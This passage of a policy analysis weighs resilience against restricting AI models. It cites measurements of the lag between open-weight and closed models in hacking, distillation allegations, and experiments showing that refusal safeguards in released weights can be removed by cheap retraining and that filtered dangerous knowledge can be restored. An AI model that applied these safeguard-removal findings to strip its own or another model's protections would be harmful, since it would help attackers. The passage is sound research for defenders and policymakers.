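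They also disagree about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by an AI system's own aims speculative, and expect many of the defences against misuse to help against that too. Toner doesn't claim that adaptation buffers would. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Toner was unsure whether AI will remain a tool, and doubted that people will always hand over power to it as cautiously as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Armies, for example, have a strong incentive to let machines make decisions because faster decisions help win battles.

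### When attack is cheaper than defence

All of these plans could fail if attacking took far fewer resources than defending. Researchers call this comparison the offence-defence balance, and Bengio and colleagues think it is still uncertain for AI. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* says the argument over releasing models has been largely ideological, because neither side has strong evidence about whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

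Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about computer security because defenders can examine their own systems from the inside and repair flaws before an attacker finds them, and AI makes this much faster. Restrictions could weaken security if they left defenders with models that refuse to look for flaws while determined attackers trained their own. They also argue that governments can shift the balance between attack and defence by funding defensive uses, so the technology alone doesn't determine it.

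Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of how technology spreads creates a difficulty, though. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations have to buy products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they can use it. They note that attackers can skip these steps. Defenders usually can't, since organisations such as hospitals and water companies adopt new technology slowly. So a tool that helps both sides equally in a laboratory may help attackers first in practice.

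How often attacks happen also depends on more than how difficult they are. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Toner recalled a reader's comment that it would be easy to drive a truck up to a water treatment plant and dump in poison. Someone else had mentioned a video about making a bomb from things sold past airport security. Toner found both examples encouraging because, as far as Toner knew, nobody had carried out either attack, or anyone who had tried had been caught.

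How reassuring this is depends on why such attacks are rare. If very few people want to commit them, better tools may not change much, but if quite a few people want to and lack the skill, AI could remove the main obstacle. Poisoning a reservoir takes little skill, so its rarity suggests that motive matters a lot. But an attacker might be more drawn to causing a pandemic because it could kill so many more people.

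### When defenders have to cover everything

Some advocates of restriction think resilience will fail in the long run because attackers choose which weapon defenders will face. A sufficiently capable AI system might design many new weapons, and society would need an affordable defence against every one of them before it could safely let such systems spread. It seems unlikely that such a defence would exist for every weapon.

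Some defences work against many weapons, which partly answers the objection. Backup power keeps a hospital running whatever caused the blackout, and Toner favours medical research that would work against many pathogens. Whichever weapon they choose, attackers also have to take some of the same steps, such as buying materials or recruiting help, which police and intelligence agencies can watch for.

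General defences protect against many threats, but nobody can show that they would stop a weapon nobody has imagined. This objection is therefore a reason to restrict AI systems that can invent new kinds of weapons, at least until someone has tested what they can do. It is a much weaker reason to restrict a model that helps with a familiar attack for which defences already exist. Building more defences reduces the number of models that governments need to restrict, even if that number never reaches zero.

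### Several threats at once, and very little time

The condition D ≤ S − F treats each threat separately, but real defenders share staff and money across threats. Suppose two threats become foreseeable on the same day, each with a buffer of 24 months, and each defence needs 18 months of work by the same specialists. Either defence alone would be ready in time. If the specialists build one after the other, the second is ready after 36 months, a year too late.

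Toner would be pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic disruption, international crises and a danger of losing control of AI. The best reply to this concern is to begin with measures that help against several threats, and to involve more people. Toner points out that local governments, start-ups and individuals can all contribute to resilience, whereas only a few governments can negotiate a treaty. Involving more people helps with tasks that many can do, such as updating software, but not when every threat needs the same few experts.

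Very fast progress could also eliminate the buffer, for example if someone discovered a technique that made existing open-weight models much better at hacking. The models would already be on thousands of computers, so controlling their release would be impossible, and only defences already in place would help. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses this kind of improvement, which comes from outside the model itself, and presents resilience as protection against risks that other forms of governance miss.

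Faster AI might speed up defence as well as attack. An AI system can write a software repair in minutes, which would shorten the research and programming part of D. The rest of D involves testing the repair, persuading thousands of organisations to install it and replacing equipment that can't run it. AI may not speed up these steps nearly as much. During very rapid progress, the slow human steps would take up a growing share of the buffer.

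### If defences fail, would prevention work?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, raised the main worry. He said many people reject adaptation buffers because they don't think good adaptations exist, particularly in biology. If amateurs could create new pandemics, fighting each one would be such a burden that the only reasonable course would be to stop people from making them. Wiblin had recently interviewed Andrew Snyder-Beattie about a plan that might make society resilient to such pandemics, but he thought it would be hard to carry out and might not work. People might later conclude that nonproliferation had been the only option.

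Toner agreed that buffers might fail but argued that this wouldn't make nonproliferation work, since the models would "proliferate anyway". Toner would still use many tools, including police surveillance of terrorist groups, checks on DNA orders and models that refuse to help, and hoped that authorities could contain an attack before it became a catastrophe. But Toner thought most of the effort should go into resilience rather than restricting models.

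Toner is logically right that showing one plan may fail doesn't show that another will succeed. Advocates of permanent prevention have to explain how it could last while dangerous models keep getting cheaper. Wiblin seemed to accept this, agreeing that restricting models isn't a long-term solution.

A temporary restriction can still be useful when defences fail. Suppose that after a capability spreads, an undefended world faces a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. A three-year delay avoids about 6% of total risk, even if nobody ever builds a defence. The delay is worth even more if defenders can solve the problem in that time. So poor prospects for defence remove one reason for delay but leave another, and they may make people willing to accept the drawbacks of a longer delay.

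Toner would presumably answer that each extra year of delay is harder to achieve, because the controls have to become broader as costs fall. Whether another year is worthwhile depends on how much danger remains, how many attackers the controls stop, and how much freedom people lose. Toner's claim that nonproliferation won't work is convincing for the tenth year of delay, but much less convincing for the first.

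If both strategies fail, the remaining option is to develop dangerous capabilities more slowly. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies proposed a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council discusses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Slowing the most advanced developers could lengthen the buffer for capabilities already forecast, provided that developers elsewhere also slowed down. Toner says the argument against nonproliferation doesn't apply to policies aimed at frontier systems.

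### How much delay, and for how long

Advocates of resilience mostly accept some restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access might help in the short run, and that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour nonproliferation, would share technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

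*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both safeguards and resilience, and calls resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult. It says powerful AI can be expected to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place. Climate policy has long included both preventing harm and adapting to it, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that adaptation receives 27% of spending.

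People still disagree about how long a restriction should last. Kapoor and Narayanan think it can delay the spread of a capability by a few months, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny access indefinitely. A short delay helps only those defenders who already have a plan and the money and people to carry it out.

They also disagree about priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments which rely on restriction will neglect the defences they need when it fails. The worry is reasonable because officials have limited time and a ban can look like a solution. But neglecting defences is easier to correct than allowing a model's weights to be published, because a government that starts late can still partly catch up and nobody can take back published weights.

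## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

Whether defenders finish in time depends on how long a dangerous capability takes to spread once one developer has it. It can spread in four ways:

- A developer publishes a model's weights, and anyone can download them.
- Another developer trains a similar model with its own data and computing power (replication).
- Another developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation).
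- Someone steals the weights, or the secrets needed to build a similar model.

These often happen together. Moonshot had to train its Kimi models before it could publish them, and the US government accuses the company of distilling American models to train Kimi.

Publication spreads a capability to the most people, because one company can give it to everybody. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Assuming no other open-weight model was better than Ergo, Moonshot's decision to publish its weights shortened the lag by 84 days.

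Leading companies can replicate each other's capabilities even faster. OpenAI had nearly matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability about a month after Anthropic announced the model. OpenAI also keeps its best models closed, so this didn't give criminals the ability. But each additional company that has a capability could publish it or have it stolen.

There is little public evidence about theft. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Stolen weights would let a rival run the original model the same day, while trade secrets help it train its own model sooner. The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because successful thieves have reason to hide them.

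### Distillation and the dispute over it

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A team pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it as often as it likes. The student doesn't get all of the teacher's abilities, and it still needs a lot of computing power.

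On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations. The agencies say that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against four American model families since late 2024, that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They describe fake accounts, resellers that removed identifying information, and systems that automatically switched routes when an American company blocked one. They call distillation the core of how these companies build models.

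The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that they said they were open to acting when it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

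The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is common in China. But many of them describe small or specialised models, so they are not enough to determine how much the best Chinese models owe to distillation.

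By blocking distillation, American companies could lengthen China's lag considerably if distillation is the main reason for its progress, but would slow Chinese developers only somewhat if it is one factor among several. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting the practice, Axios reports. The agencies also suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

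A developer can also delay distillation by limiting access to a model. Rivals can't collect millions of answers without that access, so Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview probably made it harder to copy.

### Why cheaper training helps leaders and followers

Even if nobody distilled, stole or published anything, capabilities would still spread, because it keeps getting cheaper to train a model of a given ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how this happens. A developer spends money on chips, the chips perform a number of calculations, and the training method turns those calculations into performance. In symbols:

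p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

Here i is the money spent, f<sub>h</sub> converts money into calculations, and f<sub>a</sub> converts calculations into performance, p. Better chips improve f<sub>h</sub>, and better training methods improve f<sub>a</sub>. The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

Each year, these improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it (the access effect). They also increase the performance that a given budget buys, which helps the leaders too (the performance effect).

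Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with a dangerous ability, X. As efficiency improves, the large developer gets X first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large developer has much more capable models and may have found another dangerous ability that nobody else can reach. The large developer can stay ahead as long as capabilities can still improve, but everyone eventually gets X.

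The example assumes that budgets never change, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Leading developers have widened their advantage by keeping their best methods secret and by increasing their spending much faster than others have, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Publishing a model's weights reduces that advantage, because the individual can use the model without waiting until they can afford to train one.

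### Using newer AI to defend against older AI

If closed models stay ahead of open-weight models, defenders can repeat what Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview and use each new closed model to repair flaws before an open-weight model can find them. If the lag stays at five months, defenders will have five months to install each round of repairs.

Pilz and colleagues identify several conditions for using a more capable model to defend against a weaker one. The gap between the two models has to be large enough to matter, and it is smaller when the attacker is a hostile government than when it is an individual. Defenders may also need legal permission to let an AI system enter sensitive networks and make decisions there. Above all, the technology must not favour attackers too heavily. A model that is excellent at predicting protein structures may still not find a cure for a toxin that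 someone designed with a slightly worse model.

The leader's advantage also shrinks when a better model is no longer more useful for a task. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later progress hardly helped with that task. The same could happen with a dangerous task, such as guiding someone through making a known virus. Defenders can still run many more copies of their models than an attacker, which helps with searching code but doesn't make a factory produce vaccines much faster.

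Not every dangerous capability starts with the biggest developers. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, an early protein-structure predictor, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. A laboratory with a modest budget could be the first to build a dangerous biological design tool. There may then be no period when only a few large companies have it.

### How quickly the cost of a capability falls

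In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly training methods improve. They used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. To estimate how much ability extra computing adds, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family share a training method but use different amounts of computing. When leading models improved by more than their extra computing could explain, the researchers attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods.

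Their equation is C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's ability, F is the computing used to train it and b is the quality of the method. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing needed for a fixed ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from one (no improvement) to 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about three.

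If the cost of training a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it takes ln R / ln g years to fall by a total factor of R. For example, if the cost falls sixfold each year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about 2.6 years (ln 100 / ln 6).

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until it costs $1 million | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
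| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

These figures cover only computing costs. Developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and those costs may fall more slowly. The calculation also assumes that everyone learns about better methods at once, so it overstates outsiders' progress when companies keep those methods secret.

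Other assumptions make the times too long. The table leaves out cheaper chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times more computing each year. Combining this with the sixfold rate shortens 2.6 years to about 2.2, and 5.1 years to about 4.5. Ho and colleagues also left distilled models out of their data, so a developer who can train on a stronger model's answers might need less computing than they estimate. According to the three US agencies, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training one model excludes the cost of distilled data.

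The $10,000 column is the least certain. Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve equally quickly for large and small training runs because they didn't have enough data to test this, but they note that progress might be faster for large runs. If so, the cost would fall quickly from $100 million and then more slowly as it approached $10,000, and a lone amateur would have to wait longer than the table shows.

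### How far open-weight models trail at hacking

The best public measurements of the lag for a dangerous capability are for hacking, and they come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared their release dates with those of closed models that performed about as well.

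One part of the study used 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 needed roughly one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

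The other part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack on its own in simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was released.

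UK AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind. In unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose result on the simulated network implies more than seven months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The researchers ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

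UK AISI notes that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It had fewer simulated networks than short tasks and considers the network evidence weaker. The networks had no human defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. When a model got stuck, the researchers couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The results apply only to hacking, so they don't estimate the lag for biological weapons.

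### Kimi K3 and its successor

Later that month, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it can turn each one into an attack. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wide gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

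The most serious result on ExploitBench is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The leading American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models had succeeded six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

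This probably doesn't contradict the earlier study. A lag of four to seven months would put Kimi K3, released in July, level with closed models released between December and March. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released in April, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had seen. A model can be only a few months behind and still score much lower if the leading models have just improved sharply.

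The Decoder suggests another explanation. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude, the model would have picked up general coding skills but little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those answers. UK AISI and CAISI turned off such filters when they tested the American models, so they measured skills that a developer training on those models' answers would rarely have seen.

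If that was the reason, it didn't hold Moonshot back for long. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, from June. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Moonshot might have found ways around the filters, or the skill might have come with general improvements in coding, as it did for Mythos Preview.

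The individual scores come from only a few attempts. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that, on one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. Ten attempts are too few to show that either model was better. Neither model completed the full attack on the hardest network. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

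UK AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July, but an attacker can now do more with the models that are four to seven months behind. In July, the best open-weight model got stuck about a third of the way through a network with weak security. By November, anyone could download one that sometimes broke into networks with better security.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags behind the frontier range from about two to eight months. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the estimate in DeepSeek's technical paper.

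| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's published scores | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek, in its technical paper | Comparison with leading closed models | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, while CAISI committed to a set in advance and included two that weren't public, so developers couldn't train for them. Some benchmarks are also too easy to separate good models from very good ones. On competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On one of the private tests, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored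 78%.

A model can also be further behind in some fields than in others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, but matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. Defenders who relied on the overall lag would therefore have overestimated how long they had by about two months. In biology, the lag could instead be longer than the overall one, but no public measurement of it covers the skills that matter for weapons.

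Estimates also depend on the start and end dates used. Most researchers count from the release of the closed model, but its developer had the model before then and could have warned defenders earlier. The end date can be the day the later model comes out or the day people can download it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months after Mythos 5, but people could not download it until a month after that.

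It isn't clear that the lag is still getting shorter. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, used other researchers' data to put the general lag at four to eight months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, was six to seven months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations article says the overall gap between American and Chinese models may be widening. These ranges overlap, and each depends on a handful of models. A lag of roughly three to eight months fits most of the recent evidence.

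### How much time defenders get

People with small budgets can download a model comparable to the best ones long before they can afford to train one. Suppose Mythos 5 cost $100 million to train. If training costs fall sixfold a year, a group with $1 million to spend on computing would have to wait about 31 months to train something similar, and a person with $10,000 would have to wait about five years. Both could instead download a comparable model after five months and pay only to run it.

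To publish the model, a developer needs only the money to train it and the willingness to give it away. If training costs fall sixfold each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million in a year and less than $3 million in two. An agreement among today's few leading developers not to publish might therefore extend the buffer by only a year or two, until others could afford to train the model.

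A defence such as replacing vulnerable equipment at a thousand water plants might take 18 months. If nobody foresaw the capability, work would start on the day a closed model demonstrated it. An open-weight model would follow four to seven months later, leaving a buffer 11 to 14 months too short. If every developer able to match the model waited another three months before publishing, the buffer would grow to between seven and ten months, and the work would still finish eight to 11 months late.

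The delay does more good than this suggests, because many plants would be protected before the whole job was finished. If workers protect the plants at a steady rate over the 18 months, plants are exposed for an average of (18 − B)<sup>2</sup> / 36 months, where B is the buffer in months and plants protected in time count as zero.

| Lag | Delay in publishing | Buffer | Defence finishes late by | Average exposure per plant |
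|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 4 months | 14 months | 5.4 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 7 months | 11 months | 3.4 months |
| 7 months | None | 7 months | 11 months | 3.4 months |
| 7 months | 3 months | 10 months | 8 months | 1.8 months |

The three-month delay reduces average exposure by 38% if the lag is four months and by 47% if it is seven. This assumes that plants are equally important and that workers start at once.

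Without the delay, defenders would have to start 11 to 14 months before the closed model appeared to finish on time. With it, they could start eight to 11 months before. An early forecast therefore helps defenders more than any delay of a few months. If no developer published, and nobody stole or distilled the model, the group with $1 million would need 31 months at the sixfold rate, and the defence would be ready 13 months early. At a fiftyfold rate, the top of the range that Ho and colleagues give, the group would need 14 months, and the defence would be four months late.

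## Experiments on safeguards in released models and on help given to novices

Defenders have only a short time before a capable model's weights spread. That would matter less if developers could leave the dangerous capability out of the published version, or if the capability gave attackers little help. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in biology.

### Why refusals fail after release

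Monitoring and account bans stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because requests to a downloaded copy never reach the developer's computers. Tse and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as looking for patterns of abuse on similar closed models and checking the altered versions that people post publicly. Neither shows what someone does on a private machine. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

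The main protection left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is weak because it changes the model's outputs much more than its underlying knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such training as a thin "wrapper" over the model's abilities. Even methods meant to stop users from removing this wrapper through further training had consistently failed within several hundred training steps, each of which is one small adjustment to the weights. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, have mostly just hidden it.

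Training can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data had this effect, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less safe without noticing.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned dangerous biology would be harder to misuse. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all of the text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms common in papers on risky biology, such as "pathogen".

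The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder filter used a small AI model to review the flagged documents in the final stage and keep the harmless ones, so it removed only 5% of the documents in that stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

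The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the standard version of this test by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped items that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version in which a model rated each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

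The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about the excluded subjects. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the added safeguards.

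Running 10,000 steps costs very little, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues report that the questions and documents they used, together with related sets, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect a truly dangerous collection to take more expertise. Filtering would therefore do more to stop an amateur than a trained biologist who knows which papers to collect.

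Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, made it much harder for models to use the passage. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

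O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. This is a good answer if the person needs one fact, but it is less reassuring if they have 20 papers and a failed experiment and want a model to work out what went wrong.

The researchers' models were small, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. The small models couldn't hold a conversation, and they answered factual questions instead of planning laboratory work. The researchers also warn that a better attack than theirs might recover the knowledge sooner.

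### Making the knowledge harder to restore

Later experiments suggest that filtering can be much stronger than it was in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, since a harmless article can contain one dangerous sentence. Their models were too small to have real dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

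The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter a much larger model. Rathi and Radford could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, though some researchers had worried that a model has to understand a danger to recognise and refuse it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that made the model worse at medical text. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed after filtering alone. This is a large improvement, but if the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, an attacker with the right data might still pay only about $2,000 for computing.

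Maiwald and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that work with proteins instead of language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. As the filtered models grew, their ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much as that of unfiltered models, compared with 99% for other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. The missing data would also be easy to find, because public databases contain many viral protein sequences.

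Another approach confines dangerous knowledge to one part of the network, which the developer removes before publishing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run could then produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. However, someone with the right data might still be able to teach the published model the removed knowledge.

### Testing the models that people download

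Most experiments on filtering use models far weaker than the ones an attacker would choose. There is less evidence about the leading open-weight models, and much of it comes from their developers. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection AI reports that no other open-weight model that balanced refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones comparably well refused or redirected more harmful requests. About one harmful request in nine got past Beam's safeguards before anyone had tampered with the model.

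The outside firms Gray Swan and Irregular also tested Beam before its release, Gray Swan for resistance to manipulation and Irregular for hacking ability. British and American government institutes measured Kimi K3's hacking ability. Such tests help show how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, but not how long its safeguards would last once someone started removing them.

Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before publishing them, with the kinds of retraining and editing a well-resourced group might try. Developers would then judge the release by the most dangerous version they could produce. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's abilities with and without its safeguards widens as models grow, so tests of the unaltered model could become more misleading over time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk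 Management* (2026) lists realistic tests of tampering among the unsolved problems.

Developers also follow different standards. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. One company may decide that a model is too dangerous to release while another releases a similar one after little testing.

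### What written tests suggested

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities.

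Novices also did much better on such tests when they had AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 people with little background in biology. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and the other 47, who had scientific or technical training, worked on longer tasks involving programming. Across eight sets of tasks, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence.

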